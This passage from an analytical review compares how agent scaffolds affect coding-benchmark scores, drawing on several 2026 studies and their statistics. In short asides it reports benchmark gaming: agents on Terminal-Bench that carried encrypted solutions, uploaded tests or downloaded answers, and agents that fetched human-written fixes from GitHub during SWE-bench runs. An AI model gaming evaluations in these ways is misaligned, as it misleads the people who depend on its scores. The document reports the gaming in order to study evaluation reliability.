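The kind of task may explain part of the difference. Reproducing a paper involves installing old software, running someone else's code and reading figures, while many of METR's tasks involve writing or fixing code. But a plain loop can also install software and run programs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks take place in a command-line terminal, a table compiled by the website Wizwand lists Opus 4.5 at 57.9% in Claude Code and 59.3% in Terminus, the benchmark's own simple scaffold. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026)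 tested two other models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from a related benchmark and found differences of 0 to 8 points. These differences are far smaller than the 36 points on CORE-Bench.

The absence of a user doesn't explain the difference either, because Opus 4.5 also worked without one on CORE-Bench and did very well in Claude Code. METR's explanation for the native scaffolds' ordinary performance, that no user was present, may still be right for some of its tasks.

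On their own, the CORE-Bench scores could reflect a close fit between Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, since the newest model gained the most from Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5 gained more than Sonnet 4. But if Anthropic's training had made Opus 4.5 depend on Claude Code in general, the model should also have done worse in METR's ReAct. Opus 4.5 may instead work well with any familiar and reasonably clear set of tools but badly with something in the HAL scaffolds, which would fit both results.

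The quality of the comparison scaffold therefore seems the most likely explanation. METR selects its scaffolds on development tasks and updates them as models change, while the HAL team had kept CORE-Agent fixed to compare models. Opus 4.5 scored below the older Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, which suggests the scaffold may have been limiting it, though the difference was only four tasks. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that scaffolds can fail silently and make a model look weaker than it is.

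On this reading, the three comparisons are compatible. A good minimal scaffold can match a native one, and a poor scaffold, however elaborate, can halve a model's score. Running Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in a plain loop with a shell would test this. A score near 78% would mean that CORE-Agent lowered the model's score, while a score near 42% would mean that Claude Code adds something on these tasks that a minimal scaffold does not.

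The METR comparison's results may also not hold for longer tasks. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it used. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR published an update in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Planning and context compaction could matter more on those tasks than they did in the February comparison.

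## Mid-2026: studies that found large scaffold effects, and their causes

The CORE-Bench reversal showed that a scaffold can still hold a leading model back. Two benchmarks first published in May and June 2026 tested for such effects more widely, each running the same models in seven scaffolds. They provide some of the strongest evidence that the choice of scaffold still matters.

### Seven scaffolds side by side

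Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, built 300 work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or checking expense claims against a policy. An automatic grader divides each task into three to seven parts and gives weighted credit for each part the agent completes. A run scores zero if the agent breaks a safety rule, for example by disclosing sensitive data. They ran ten models on the 274 tasks without images, once per task in each of seven scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and by 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B.

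*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds on 350 bug fixes in eight programming languages. Most of the scaffolds are general-purpose assistants, such as OpenClaw, rather than dedicated programming agents. The study ran three models in each scaffold, with three attempts per bug fix, for a total of 22,050 attempts.

The table shows the results for some of these models. The last column leaves out the two scaffolds that did worst overall in each benchmark: Goose and Nanobot in Harness-Bench, and GenericAgent and a modified version of it in Claw-SWE-Bench.

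| Benchmark and model | Best scaffold | Worst scaffold | Spread (points) | Spread without two scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.1 | 66.5 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Harness-Bench, Kimi-K3 | 69.5 | 60.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Harness-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B | 65.1 | 25.9 | 39.2 | 6.8 |
| Claw-SWE-Bench, Qwen 3.6-flash | 62.8 | 38.5 | 24.3 | 10.3 |
| Claw-SWE-Bench, GLM 5.1 | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.2 | 4.4 |
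| Claw-SWE-Bench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.7 | 71.5 | 10.2 | 5.6 |

These figures come from revised versions of both papers. Other work still cites the first versions. *Doc2Harness* (2026), for example, gives 106 tasks for Harness-Bench and a 27.4-point spread for Claw-SWE-Bench.

Leaving out the worst scaffolds after seeing the results is bound to shrink the spread, but the size of the change shows that most of the two largest spreads comes from one or two scaffolds that suited a model very badly. In Claw-SWE-Bench, GenericAgent, which is designed to save tokens, scored lowest with every model. It cost between a fifth and two-fifths as much to run as Hermes Agent, the highest scorer, so it may have scored lower partly because it did less work.

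A spread between the best and worst of seven scaffolds is also not the scaffold gap defined earlier. It picks out the two extremes, so chance alone makes it larger than zero. If seven equally good scaffolds each had a random error of 1.5 points, the highest and lowest scores would be about 4 points apart on average. The 5-point spreads in Harness-Bench, which come from single runs, could therefore be mostly noise. The usual control is to rerun the same set-up unchanged, as Liu and Han (2026) did in *What Does a Harness Buy?*

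In Harness-Bench, Yao and colleagues chose the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks, then tested these choices on the rest. Average scores differed by at most 0.14 points from those with a single scaffold for all models, but the share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.6 points. GLM-5.3 also varied more between scaffolds on completion rate, the stricter measure, than on average score. It averaged 70.3 in OpenCode and 68.6 in Codex, but completed 35.8% of tasks in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex.

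Neither benchmark includes a plain loop with a shell. The closest is Nanobot, which has a compact loop but also shortens the history. It trailed the best scaffold in Claw-SWE-Bench by 2.1 to 10.3 points and came last with six of the ten models in Harness-Bench. This is evidence against the idea that a light scaffold always does as well as a richer one, but whether it is evidence against minimal scaffolds in general depends on why the agents failed.

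### A faulty connection

The largest effect in either study came from the adapter, the code that passes a task to the scaffold and collects the result. Zheng and colleagues ran OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 through two adapters, three times each. With the bare adapter, the model had to write its changes as a text patch in the format used by Git, the version-control program. A wrong line number or a missing line break can make such a patch unusable. The grader could not apply the patch in 69.1% of tasks, and the agent passed 19.3%.

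The full adapter let the model edit the files and then had the benchmark's software export the changes. Fewer than 1.5% of patches failed to apply, and the pass rate rose to 71.2%. With the bare adapter, the agent had passed about 62% of tasks, excluding those where it produced an unusable patch, so most of the 52-point difference came from formatting rather than from worse repairs.

Terminus 2, the simple scaffold that comes with Terminal-Bench, has a milder form of this problem. It requires the model to write every action in JSON, a strict text format for data. On Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a set of 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks, 7.3% of the runs with open models had at least one rejected reply. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never had a reply rejected. Each rejection wastes only one step of a task, so this problem can't account for a very large gap.

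### Missing or unfamiliar tools

Qwen3.8-27B's low score in Goose has a more complicated explanation. Yao and colleagues inspected 261 of its runs there and found 69 calls to tools that did not exist, spread over 33 tasks. All but one of these calls were for a tool named `read` or `read_file`. OpenCode has a `read` tool, but Goose has only a shell and a tool for reading images. Other models in Goose used the shell to read text files, but Qwen often failed to do so.

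The missing tool explains at most about a third of the 39-point gap, because the 33 tasks are about 13% of those inspected and losing full marks on all of them would cut the score by only about 13 points. In other runs, Qwen reached the right decisions in Goose but kept revisiting details and never wrote the required files, while in OpenCode it wrote a plan early and carried it out. It is unclear which feature of Goose encouraged this behavior.

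Training may remove this kind of mismatch. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes Polar, a system that trains models by reinforcement learning inside unmodified scaffolds. Training raised one model's score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its native scaffold, and by 22.6 points in Codex, presumably because the model had much more to learn about Codex.

In Harbor-Index, the only consistent difference between Terminus 2 and the native scaffolds arose because Terminus 2 cannot show the model images. Given chess positions, for example, the model in Terminus 2 tried to reconstruct the board from individual pixel values and got it wrong. Training in a text-only scaffold can't fix this, because the model still never receives the image. When only one of the two scaffolds solved a task that depended on reading a figure, board or photograph, it was the native scaffold 12 times and Terminus 2 once. On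 other tasks, the count was 37 for the native scaffold and 39 for Terminus 2.

### Running out of context or time

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a context window of only 20,480 tokens, roughly the average length of the bug-fixing trajectories Peng and colleagues collected for training. In the control scaffold, the model received its full history, and the run ended when the history filled the window.

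The other version began shortening old tool results once the prompt filled half the context window. It kept the four newest results in full and only the beginning and end of older ones, with tighter limits as they aged. It also warned the model when it repeated a failing command or kept rereading files without making an edit, and it corrected a few predictable mistakes in commands. Lewis tested all these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much the shortening alone contributed.

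The table shows how many of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks the model solved.

| Context window (tokens) | Full history | Shortened history and other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

With the full history, the model solved 59 fewer tasks in the smallest window than in the largest. The changes recovered about half of that loss in the smallest window and made no difference in the largest. The pattern was the same on SWE-bench Pro, where the changes raised the number of solved tasks from 31 to 72 in a window of 49,152 tokens but had little effect in the large window, with 101 solved without them and 99 with them. The changes also helped three other models in the smallest window, with no further tuning. Each result comes from a single run per task, but the effect in the small windows is far too large to be noise.

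This is good evidence that context handling matters when a run doesn't fit in the context window, and that a plain history is enough when it does, as most bug fixes do with current models. Tasks that last for days may fill even a large window, and the advantage of context handling could then return.

Context handling can also hurt performance. In 38 of 237 inspected runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Nanobot's compaction replaced tool results with a notice before the model had seen them. In one of these runs, the model kept rereading small pieces of the source code and didn't start writing its fix until its 46th request. Part of Nanobot's poor results therefore comes from a feature that a minimal scaffold like mini-swe-agent doesn't have.

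Time limits can have the same effect as small context windows. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered its accuracy on Terminal-Bench by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so they concluded that the scaffold had slowed the model down without making it less capable. The Harbor-Index results fit this explanation. Six open models solved about as many tasks in Terminus 2 as in Claude Code, but took an average of 41 tool calls instead of 22.5, and 19 minutes instead of 11.

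### Tuning to the benchmark

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, all public, and many companies compete on its leaderboard. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair et al., 2026) lists scores for Claude Opus 4.6 that range from 58.0% in Claude Code to 81.8% in ForgeCode. Terminus 2 scored 62.9%, and Terminus-KIRA, which its developers describe as minimal, scored 74.7%. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, mini-swe-agent scored 29.8%, slightly above Claude Code and more than twice OpenHands's score. More elaborate scaffolds did not consistently score higher in these results.

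Terminal-Bench removed the entries for OB-1, an agent whose program contained encrypted solutions, and Pilot, an agent that had uploaded each task's tests during set-up. OB-1's makers apologised publicly, and Pilot's said they had included the tests by accident. In several runs, ForgeCode's agent had downloaded a solution from the internet and copied it into its own instruction file, so the maintainers changed those scores to zero. Lee and colleagues had already failed to reproduce ForgeCode's 81.8% from its public code. Without ForgeCode, the highest score on their list for Opus 4.6 in a hand-built scaffold is 75.3%.

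The remaining 17 points may still overstate how much these scaffolds would add on other tasks. Lee and colleagues describe it as standard practice for a developer to run the 89 tasks many times and keep whatever changes raise the score. Along with generally useful changes, the developer will keep some that suit only these tasks, including the 28 in which Buchanan and colleagues found defects. Repairing those defects raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the agents' order.

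On the corrected version, Terminal-Bench lists several models both in a native scaffold and in Terminus 2:

| Model | Native scaffold (%) | Terminus 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3 | 74.4 |

Each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so only Gemini 3 Pro shows a clear difference, and it did better in the simpler scaffold.

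Answers left in the test environment can distort such comparisons even when nobody intends to cheat. Many of Zheng and colleagues' containers included later history with the human-written fixes, as SWE-bench's had until 2025. When the researchers removed that history, Claude Opus 4.7's score in OpenClaw fell by 8 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2. If the fixes are left in, a scaffold that encourages thorough searching could look better only because its agent finds them more often.

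### What the model may remember on ARC-AGI-3

The largest gap for a frontier model comes from outside ordinary programming. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for GPT-6 Astra in two set-ups, at each level of reasoning effort:

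| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up (%) | Adapted set-up (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The adapted set-up changes what the model can remember, without giving it a solver or hints about the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the difference using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The set-up also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

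OpenAI changed the set-up to keep the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and to summarise long conversations through compaction instead of deleting the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with both features and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, so a set-up without them differs from the models' training conditions as well as discarding earlier information.

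GPT-6 Astra's results support this explanation. In the standard set-up, its score mostly rose with reasoning effort, perhaps because a model that thinks longer can rebuild more of its lost understanding at each turn or leave itself better notes. In the adapted set-up, the model did almost as well without extended reasoning as with the maximum, and runs cost less than in the standard set-up at every effort level.

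ARC Prize defends the standard set-up as a fair way to compare companies' models through the same minimal interface. It also argues that a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize made the same argument in its July reply to OpenAI, according to The Decoder. It now publishes results from both set-ups, since the adapted one measures how well a model performs with its developer's own memory features.

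A similar gap may exist for other companies' models. Strands Agents, a project that publishes agent software, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own scaffold, compared with a standard score of 30.16%. That scaffold may have changed other things besides the model's memory, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the cause.

These results are a serious exception to the claim that minimal scaffolds now suffice, but they do not show that a frontier model needs planning stages or subagents. A plain loop can't safely discard information that the model has learned to rely on, but it could keep the model's reasoning too and still be minimal.

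### Letting a model search for a better scaffold

If good scaffolds still help, a program might be able to find them. Lee and colleagues built a search method for this called Meta-Harness. Claude Code reads the code, scores and full trajectories of earlier scaffolds and writes new ones, then the system tests them and the cycle repeats. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds, while the weights of the model inside them stay fixed.

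Gains on the tasks used for the search are weak evidence, because some scaffold will score well by luck. Lee and colleagues kept a separate test set for text classification, where the best scaffold scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the strongest hand-built one. They also searched for a better way to show a model solved examples before it attempts a hard mathematics problem. On 200 new problems, this raised five models' average accuracy by 4.7 points over using no examples, but by only 1.3 points over an ordinary keyword search for examples. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, they searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, so the 76.4% with Opus 4.6 is not evidence of a gain on new tasks.

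*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) more strictly separated the tasks used to improve the scaffold from those used to test it. The system runs the current scaffold on a small batch of training tasks, and a coding agent investigates the failures and changes the prompt, tools or control loop. If the new version does better on the same batch, the system also tries it on separate development tasks. It records what helped and what broke, and uses that record to build the next version. Park and colleagues then ran the version with the best development score three times on test tasks that the search had not used.

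| Test tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 | Starting scaffold (%) | AutoSaddler (%) | Meta-Harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2, 300 phone-assistant tasks | 53.0 | 62.0 | 53.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 237 tasks | 37.3 | 46.9 | 35.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 40 tasks | 40.0 | 50.0 | 43.3 |

The SWE-bench Pro result is especially useful because the test tasks came from three software projects that were not used in the search, which used one project for training and two for development. On Terminal-Bench, the 10-point difference amounts to only four tasks, and the hand-built Terminus-KIRA was one task behind on average. A second search on GAIA2 reached 58.6%, a gain of 5.6 points compared with 9.0 in the first, so the result depends somewhat on luck.

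The GAIA2 scaffold also helped a model that was not used in the search. When Park and colleagues replaced Opus 4.6 with Claude Haiku 4.5, the new scaffold still scored 5.6 points higher than the original. This makes it less likely that the search only found ways to work around Opus 4.6's quirks.

The scaffold could still have adapted to GAIA2's quirks. While preparing Harbor-Index, its developers found that the GAIA2 grader rejected correct work over harmless differences in the order of events. A scaffold adapted to the order the grader accepts would score higher on new GAIA2 tasks but gain nothing elsewhere. Park and colleagues also showed how easily a search overfits. When they removed the development tasks and the step that reviewed each change, the final scaffold scored 50.6%, lower than the starting scaffold.

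The gains also depend on the starting scaffold. For SWE-bench Pro, this was SWE-agent, which was designed in 2024 for a much weaker model. Park and colleagues did not test mini-swe-agent, so simply removing SWE-agent's old commands might produce some of the 9.6-point gain. GAIA2's default agent is a ReAct loop, so the gain there is better evidence that a frontier model can still benefit from additions to a simple scaffold.

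### Elicitation headroom or a broken test?

All these changes raised a score, but not all of them reveal ability the model had failed to show. A reasonable way to separate them is by whether the model did better work or the test merely scored its work correctly.

The full adapter in Claw-SWE-Bench mainly repairs a fault in the test, because with the bare adapter GLM 5.1 often produced a change that the grader could not read. Correcting Terminal-Bench's faulty tasks is also a repair. Such faults can mislead a tester as badly as poor elicitation does, but testers find them by checking the test, not by building a more elaborate scaffold. Solutions stored in an agent or downloaded during a run are neither repairs nor better elicitation, because they raise the score without showing that the model could do the task.

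The ARC-AGI-3 gap is elicitation headroom, because the standard set-up worked as ARC Prize intended and the same model played far better when it could keep its reasoning. A tester who had only the standard result for GPT-6 Astra would have missed about 36 points, even at maximum reasoning effort. The gain from access to images is headroom for the same reason. Lewis's gains and the time-limited gap between Codex and Terminus 2 are also headroom, but only under the limits that produced them. A tester could recover much of either by allowing more context or time, without changing the scaffold.

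Qwen3.8-27B's failures in Goose are harder to classify. The test was not broken, since Goose offered a working way to read files and other models found it. Qwen could clearly do more in OpenCode, so the gap reflects ability it did not use in Goose, but it also shows a weakness in adapting to unfamiliar tools. The lower score matters to anyone who plans to use Qwen in Goose.

AutoSaddler gives the best evidence here that improving the scaffold's design can itself raise scores. Its gains of about 10 points are smaller than the largest spreads from mid-2026, but they appeared on tasks the search had not used. Measuring how much of that improvement a minimal scaffold misses would require starting the search from mini-swe-agent and testing the result on a benchmark the search did not use at all.

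## Autumn 2026: comparing a change of scaffold with a repeated run

The large spreads in Harness-Bench and Claw-SWE-Bench are hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between runs of the same agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), cited by Liu and Han, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran unchanged agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero. If a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. Two runs of the same agent would then differ by more than 4.2 points about one time in 20.

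To separate the scaffold's effect from this variation, Liu and Han ran models in three scaffolds and reran the same model in the same scaffold.

### Seven models, three scaffolds and no network

The three scaffolds were Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. The seven models were Claude Opus 5.5, two Qwen models, two DeepSeek models, GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview.

Liu and Han dropped eight of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because their tests need a public web service. They split the rest into a hard set of 45 tasks, which the benchmark's annotators expected to take a person more than an hour each, and a larger set of 447, of which 445 gave usable results. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four also attempted the larger one. Liu and Han reran every model on the hard set, using all three scaffolds for five of them.

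The agents had no network access except to the model. In an early round with web access, 312 of 439 runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the human-written fix from GitHub. Of those 312 runs, 96% passed, compared with 71% of the runs that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded all the scores from that round.

### How many outcomes change

On the hard tasks, the median flip rate was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a change of scaffold and 26% for a change of model. Changing the scaffold therefore altered the outcome of about as many tasks as running the same scaffold again. Without the two Claude Opus models, whose results were unusually stable, the rerun median rises to 16% and the scaffold median stays at 13%.

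The larger set gave a similar result with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which ran twice in every scaffold. Rerunning the same scaffold flipped the outcome on 6.3 to 7.6% of tasks, and changing the scaffold flipped it on 6.9 to 7.8%.

Even when flip rates are equal, most of the flips could favour one scaffold, so Liu and Han checked whether a scaffold won the same tasks again in a second run. For the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which exactly one of two scaffolds solved a task in each run. The same scaffold won both times in five cases, and the winner changed in seven. This is about what coin tosses would give, although 12 cases are too few to rule out a modest tendency for the same scaffold to win again.

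The agents also edited mostly the same files whichever scaffold they used. Liu and Han measured the overlap between the sets of files that two runs changed, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The average overlap was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 when the scaffold changed and 0.74 when the model changed. The measure is fairly insensitive because most of these fixes involve only one file.

### What 45 tasks and 445 tasks can detect

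With a flip rate of 13%, two runs on 45 tasks disagree on about six. Only those six help show which scaffold is better, because both scaffolds had the same result on the other 39. McNemar's exact test treats each disagreement as a coin toss. If one scaffold wins all six, the two-sided *p*-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05. If it wins five and loses one, the *p*-value is 0.22, even though its score is 9 points higher.

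Liu and Han calculate that a real difference of 13 points would reach significance only about half the time on the hard set. No difference of any size would do so 80% of the time, the usual standard for a well-powered study.

For larger sets, the smallest difference that a test detects 80% of the time is roughly

*d* = 2.8 × √(*f*/*n*),

where *f* is the flip rate and *n* is the number of tasks. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a significance threshold of 5%, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detection. With a flip rate of 13% and 445 tasks, *d* is 0.048, or about 5 points. Liu and Han's exact calculation gives 5.2.

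Many advertised improvements are smaller than this. Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM-5.3, claimed that its ZCode scaffold scored 2.4 points higher than Claude Code with the same model. With one run per scaffold and a 13% flip rate, detecting an advantage of that size would take about 1,800 tasks, more than three times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

Chance can also explain most of the spread on a small leaderboard. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* ran the model Kimi K3 in 12 scaffold configurations, with 30 runs each. Codex came first with 66.7%, and OpenCode and Hermes came last with 50.0%, a difference of five passes. If reruns of those tasks also flip 13% of outcomes, the best and worst of 12 equally good scaffolds would differ by between four and five passes on average. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that any of the 12 is better than the others.

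To show that two scaffolds perform similarly, a study needs an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter. Finding no significant difference in a small study is not enough. Liu and Han checked whether the whole 90% interval for the difference was within 2, 3 or 5 points of zero. They first chose a margin of 10 points, then tightened it to 5 after running the larger set.

Even on a large set, a tester who makes only one run may report a scaffold effect that would not be significant over two. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart in the first run on the larger set. In the second run, OpenCode led by 3.4 points, and the difference was significant even after correction for testing three pairs of scaffolds. Over both runs, OpenCode led by 1.8 points, and the difference was not significant.

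### Claude Code against mini-swe-agent

The most useful comparison for the scaffold gap is between Claude Code and mini-swe-agent. The results here are from the larger set. The DeepSeek scores are averages of two runs, and the Opus row covers the 391 tasks that all three scaffolds completed.

| Model | Claude Code (%) | mini-swe-agent (%) | Difference (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
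| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7 | 71.5 | −1.8 | −4.7 to +1.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2 | 79.3 | −1.4 | −3.7 to +1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4 | 81.8 | +1.6 | 0.0 to +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 93.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 to +3.9 |
| Average | | | +0.2 | −0.9 to +1.2 |

Claude Code's lead averages 0.2 points across the four models, and the interval excludes an average difference of more than 1.2 points in either direction. This is much stronger evidence that the scaffolds perform similarly than finding no difference on a few dozen tasks would be.

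The average combines two small deficits with two small leads, so it does not apply to each model separately. A test of whether the four models really differ gives a *p*-value of 0.06. For any one model, the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points, but often not one of 2 or 3. On the hard tasks, Claude Code led by an average of 0.4 points across all seven models, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to +2.9.

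Opus 5.5 matters most here because Claude Code is its native scaffold and connects to it directly. Claude Code reaches other companies' models through a compatibility layer, which might have lowered their scores. Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs in Claude Code, compared with 37 in mini-swe-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

On the larger set, Opus passed 11 tasks in Claude Code that it failed in mini-swe-agent, and the reverse happened on three. The *p*-value is 0.057, or 0.17 after correction for the three pairs of scaffolds. Claude Code's 2-point lead may be chance, but 2 points is a larger difference in odds when pass rates are this close to 100%. Claude Code had 372 passes and 19 failures, and mini-swe-agent had 364 passes and 27 failures, so the odds ratio is 1.45. The odds ratio is about the same between Anthropic's reported score for Claude Sonnet 4 and that model's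 score in mini-swe-agent, which differ by 7.8 points.

The results on the hard tasks don't show whether this advantage is real. An odds ratio of 1.45 would raise 37 passes out of 45 to about 39, and a difference of two tasks is well within the variation between runs. The safest conclusion is that Claude Code adds between 0 and 4 points for Opus 5.5 on these tasks.

### Removing parts of Claude Code

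Liu and Han also tested changes to Claude Code, using the earlier model Claude Opus 5 on the hard tasks. The unmodified scaffold passed 36, 35 and 35 tasks in three runs. When they removed the file-editing tools and the model had to edit through the shell, it passed 36 and 37. With the editing tools but no shell, it passed 34, as did a year-old release of Claude Code.

In a 2024 test on 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 23 fewer tasks without SWE-agent's `edit` command. Opus 5 apparently doesn't need such a command, although a test on 45 tasks could fail to detect a drop of several percentage points. The modified scaffold was not minimal, because it kept Claude Code's long prompt and context compaction.

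In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the parts of one lightweight scaffold in 176 matched settings. They too found that models proficient with the shell worked well with a shell alone at a much lower cost.

One of Liu and Han's tests favored the more elaborate scaffolds. They switched off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's private reasoning ("thinking") and ran the hard tasks twice in each scaffold. The model's score fell by 11 points in mini-swe-agent but rose by 2 in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode. A minimal scaffold may depend more on a model's ability to think before it acts. The evidence is weak because the *p*-value for mini-swe-agent is 0.04 and this was one of three comparisons.

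### OpenCode's losses and gains

The clearest exception to the pattern is OpenCode's low score with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, 7.9 points below Claude Code and 9.2 below mini-swe-agent. Both differences are larger than the roughly 5 points needed for reliable detection on that set.

The likely cause is a limit of 32,000 tokens on a single response. When Qwen reached it in OpenCode, the response stopped partway through its reasoning and the run could end there. This happened in 34 runs, of which 33 failed. In 32 of them, the model had not yet changed any code. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 runs, but it then prompted the model to continue, and only one run ended at the limit. Mini-swe-agent's longest response was 13,000 tokens, so the limit never affected its runs.

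Without the tasks on which a limit or fault ended a run, OpenCode's deficit falls to 3.4 points against Claude Code and 4.6 against mini-swe-agent, so cut-off responses may account for about half of the loss. Liu and Han tested this by raising the limit on 73 affected tasks. OpenCode then passed 99 of 146 attempts, compared with 86 under the old limit (*p* = 0.076). This result is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

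They also gave OpenCode the prompt that Claude Code uses to make a model continue. On 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed after such problems, it passed 63% of new attempts with the prompt and 59% without it. The unmodified scaffold passed so many mainly because the cut-offs often did not recur. A developer who added a feature, reran only the failed tasks and saw 63% pass could easily credit the feature with an improvement that came from rerunning them.

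Another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did best in OpenCode, where it passed 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, compared with 21 and 20 in mini-swe-agent. The lead is 14 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. This is the largest of the 21 differences that Liu and Han measured on the hard set, and the largest of many noisy differences usually overstates the true effect. The lead was only 1.8 points on the other 445 tasks, and about 3 points across all 490.

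*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) described an earlier version of the study with five models. The only clear scaffold effect in that version was OpenCode's loss. OpenCode's lead appeared when Liu and Han added DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A reader of the earlier results could reasonably have ranked OpenCode as the weakest of the three scaffolds, but adding one model undermined that ranking.

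Mini-swe-agent has no context compaction, and with Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of its 45 runs on the hard set overflowed the model's 131,000-token context window. But the other two scaffolds, which do shorten the history, solved only three of those 11 tasks between them, so most of the overflows happened on tasks that the model was failing anyway.

### Other comparisons of pass rates

Simple scaffolds might be less of a handicap in bug fixing than in other work, so Liu and Han also ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice per scaffold on two other benchmarks. On 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks, the 90% intervals exclude a difference of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the other, and the intervals include differences of up to about 5 points.

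In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) compared scaffolds on a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. They corrected or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, which left 642. Faulty tasks are therefore less likely to have hidden a difference between scaffolds. They ran three models once per task in mini-swe-agent, OpenCode and Pi, an open-source scaffold with tools for reading, searching and editing.

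| Model | mini-swe-agent (%) | Pi (%) | OpenCode (%) | OpenCode minus mini-swe-agent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | +0.8 (−1.0 to +2.6) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | +0.2 (−1.1 to +1.4) |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | +1.7 (−0.6 to +4.0) |

OpenCode scored slightly higher than mini-swe-agent with all three models, by less than 1 point on average, and none of these differences is significant. The only large effect was with Inkling, which scored 5.8 points lower in Pi than in mini-swe-agent and 7.5 points lower than in OpenCode. Pi did worse with this model even though it has more tools than mini-swe-agent, which provides only a shell.

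Dan and colleagues calculated that the choice of scaffold explains 0.3% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of model explains 2.7%. These percentages are small because most of the variation comes from the tasks and from chance. Scores typically differ from the average by 1.3 points across scaffolds and 3.9 points across models. High scores also leave little room for a gap between scaffolds, at least for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

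Faults in the test environment caused some of the differences. OpenCode and Pi gave the agent a different version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with its own version of Node and the grader then crashed. Kimi K3 lost five tasks this way in Pi and two in OpenCode. The only significant difference for either GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 was Kimi K3's deficit of 11 tasks in Pi, and up to three of those may be due to this fault.

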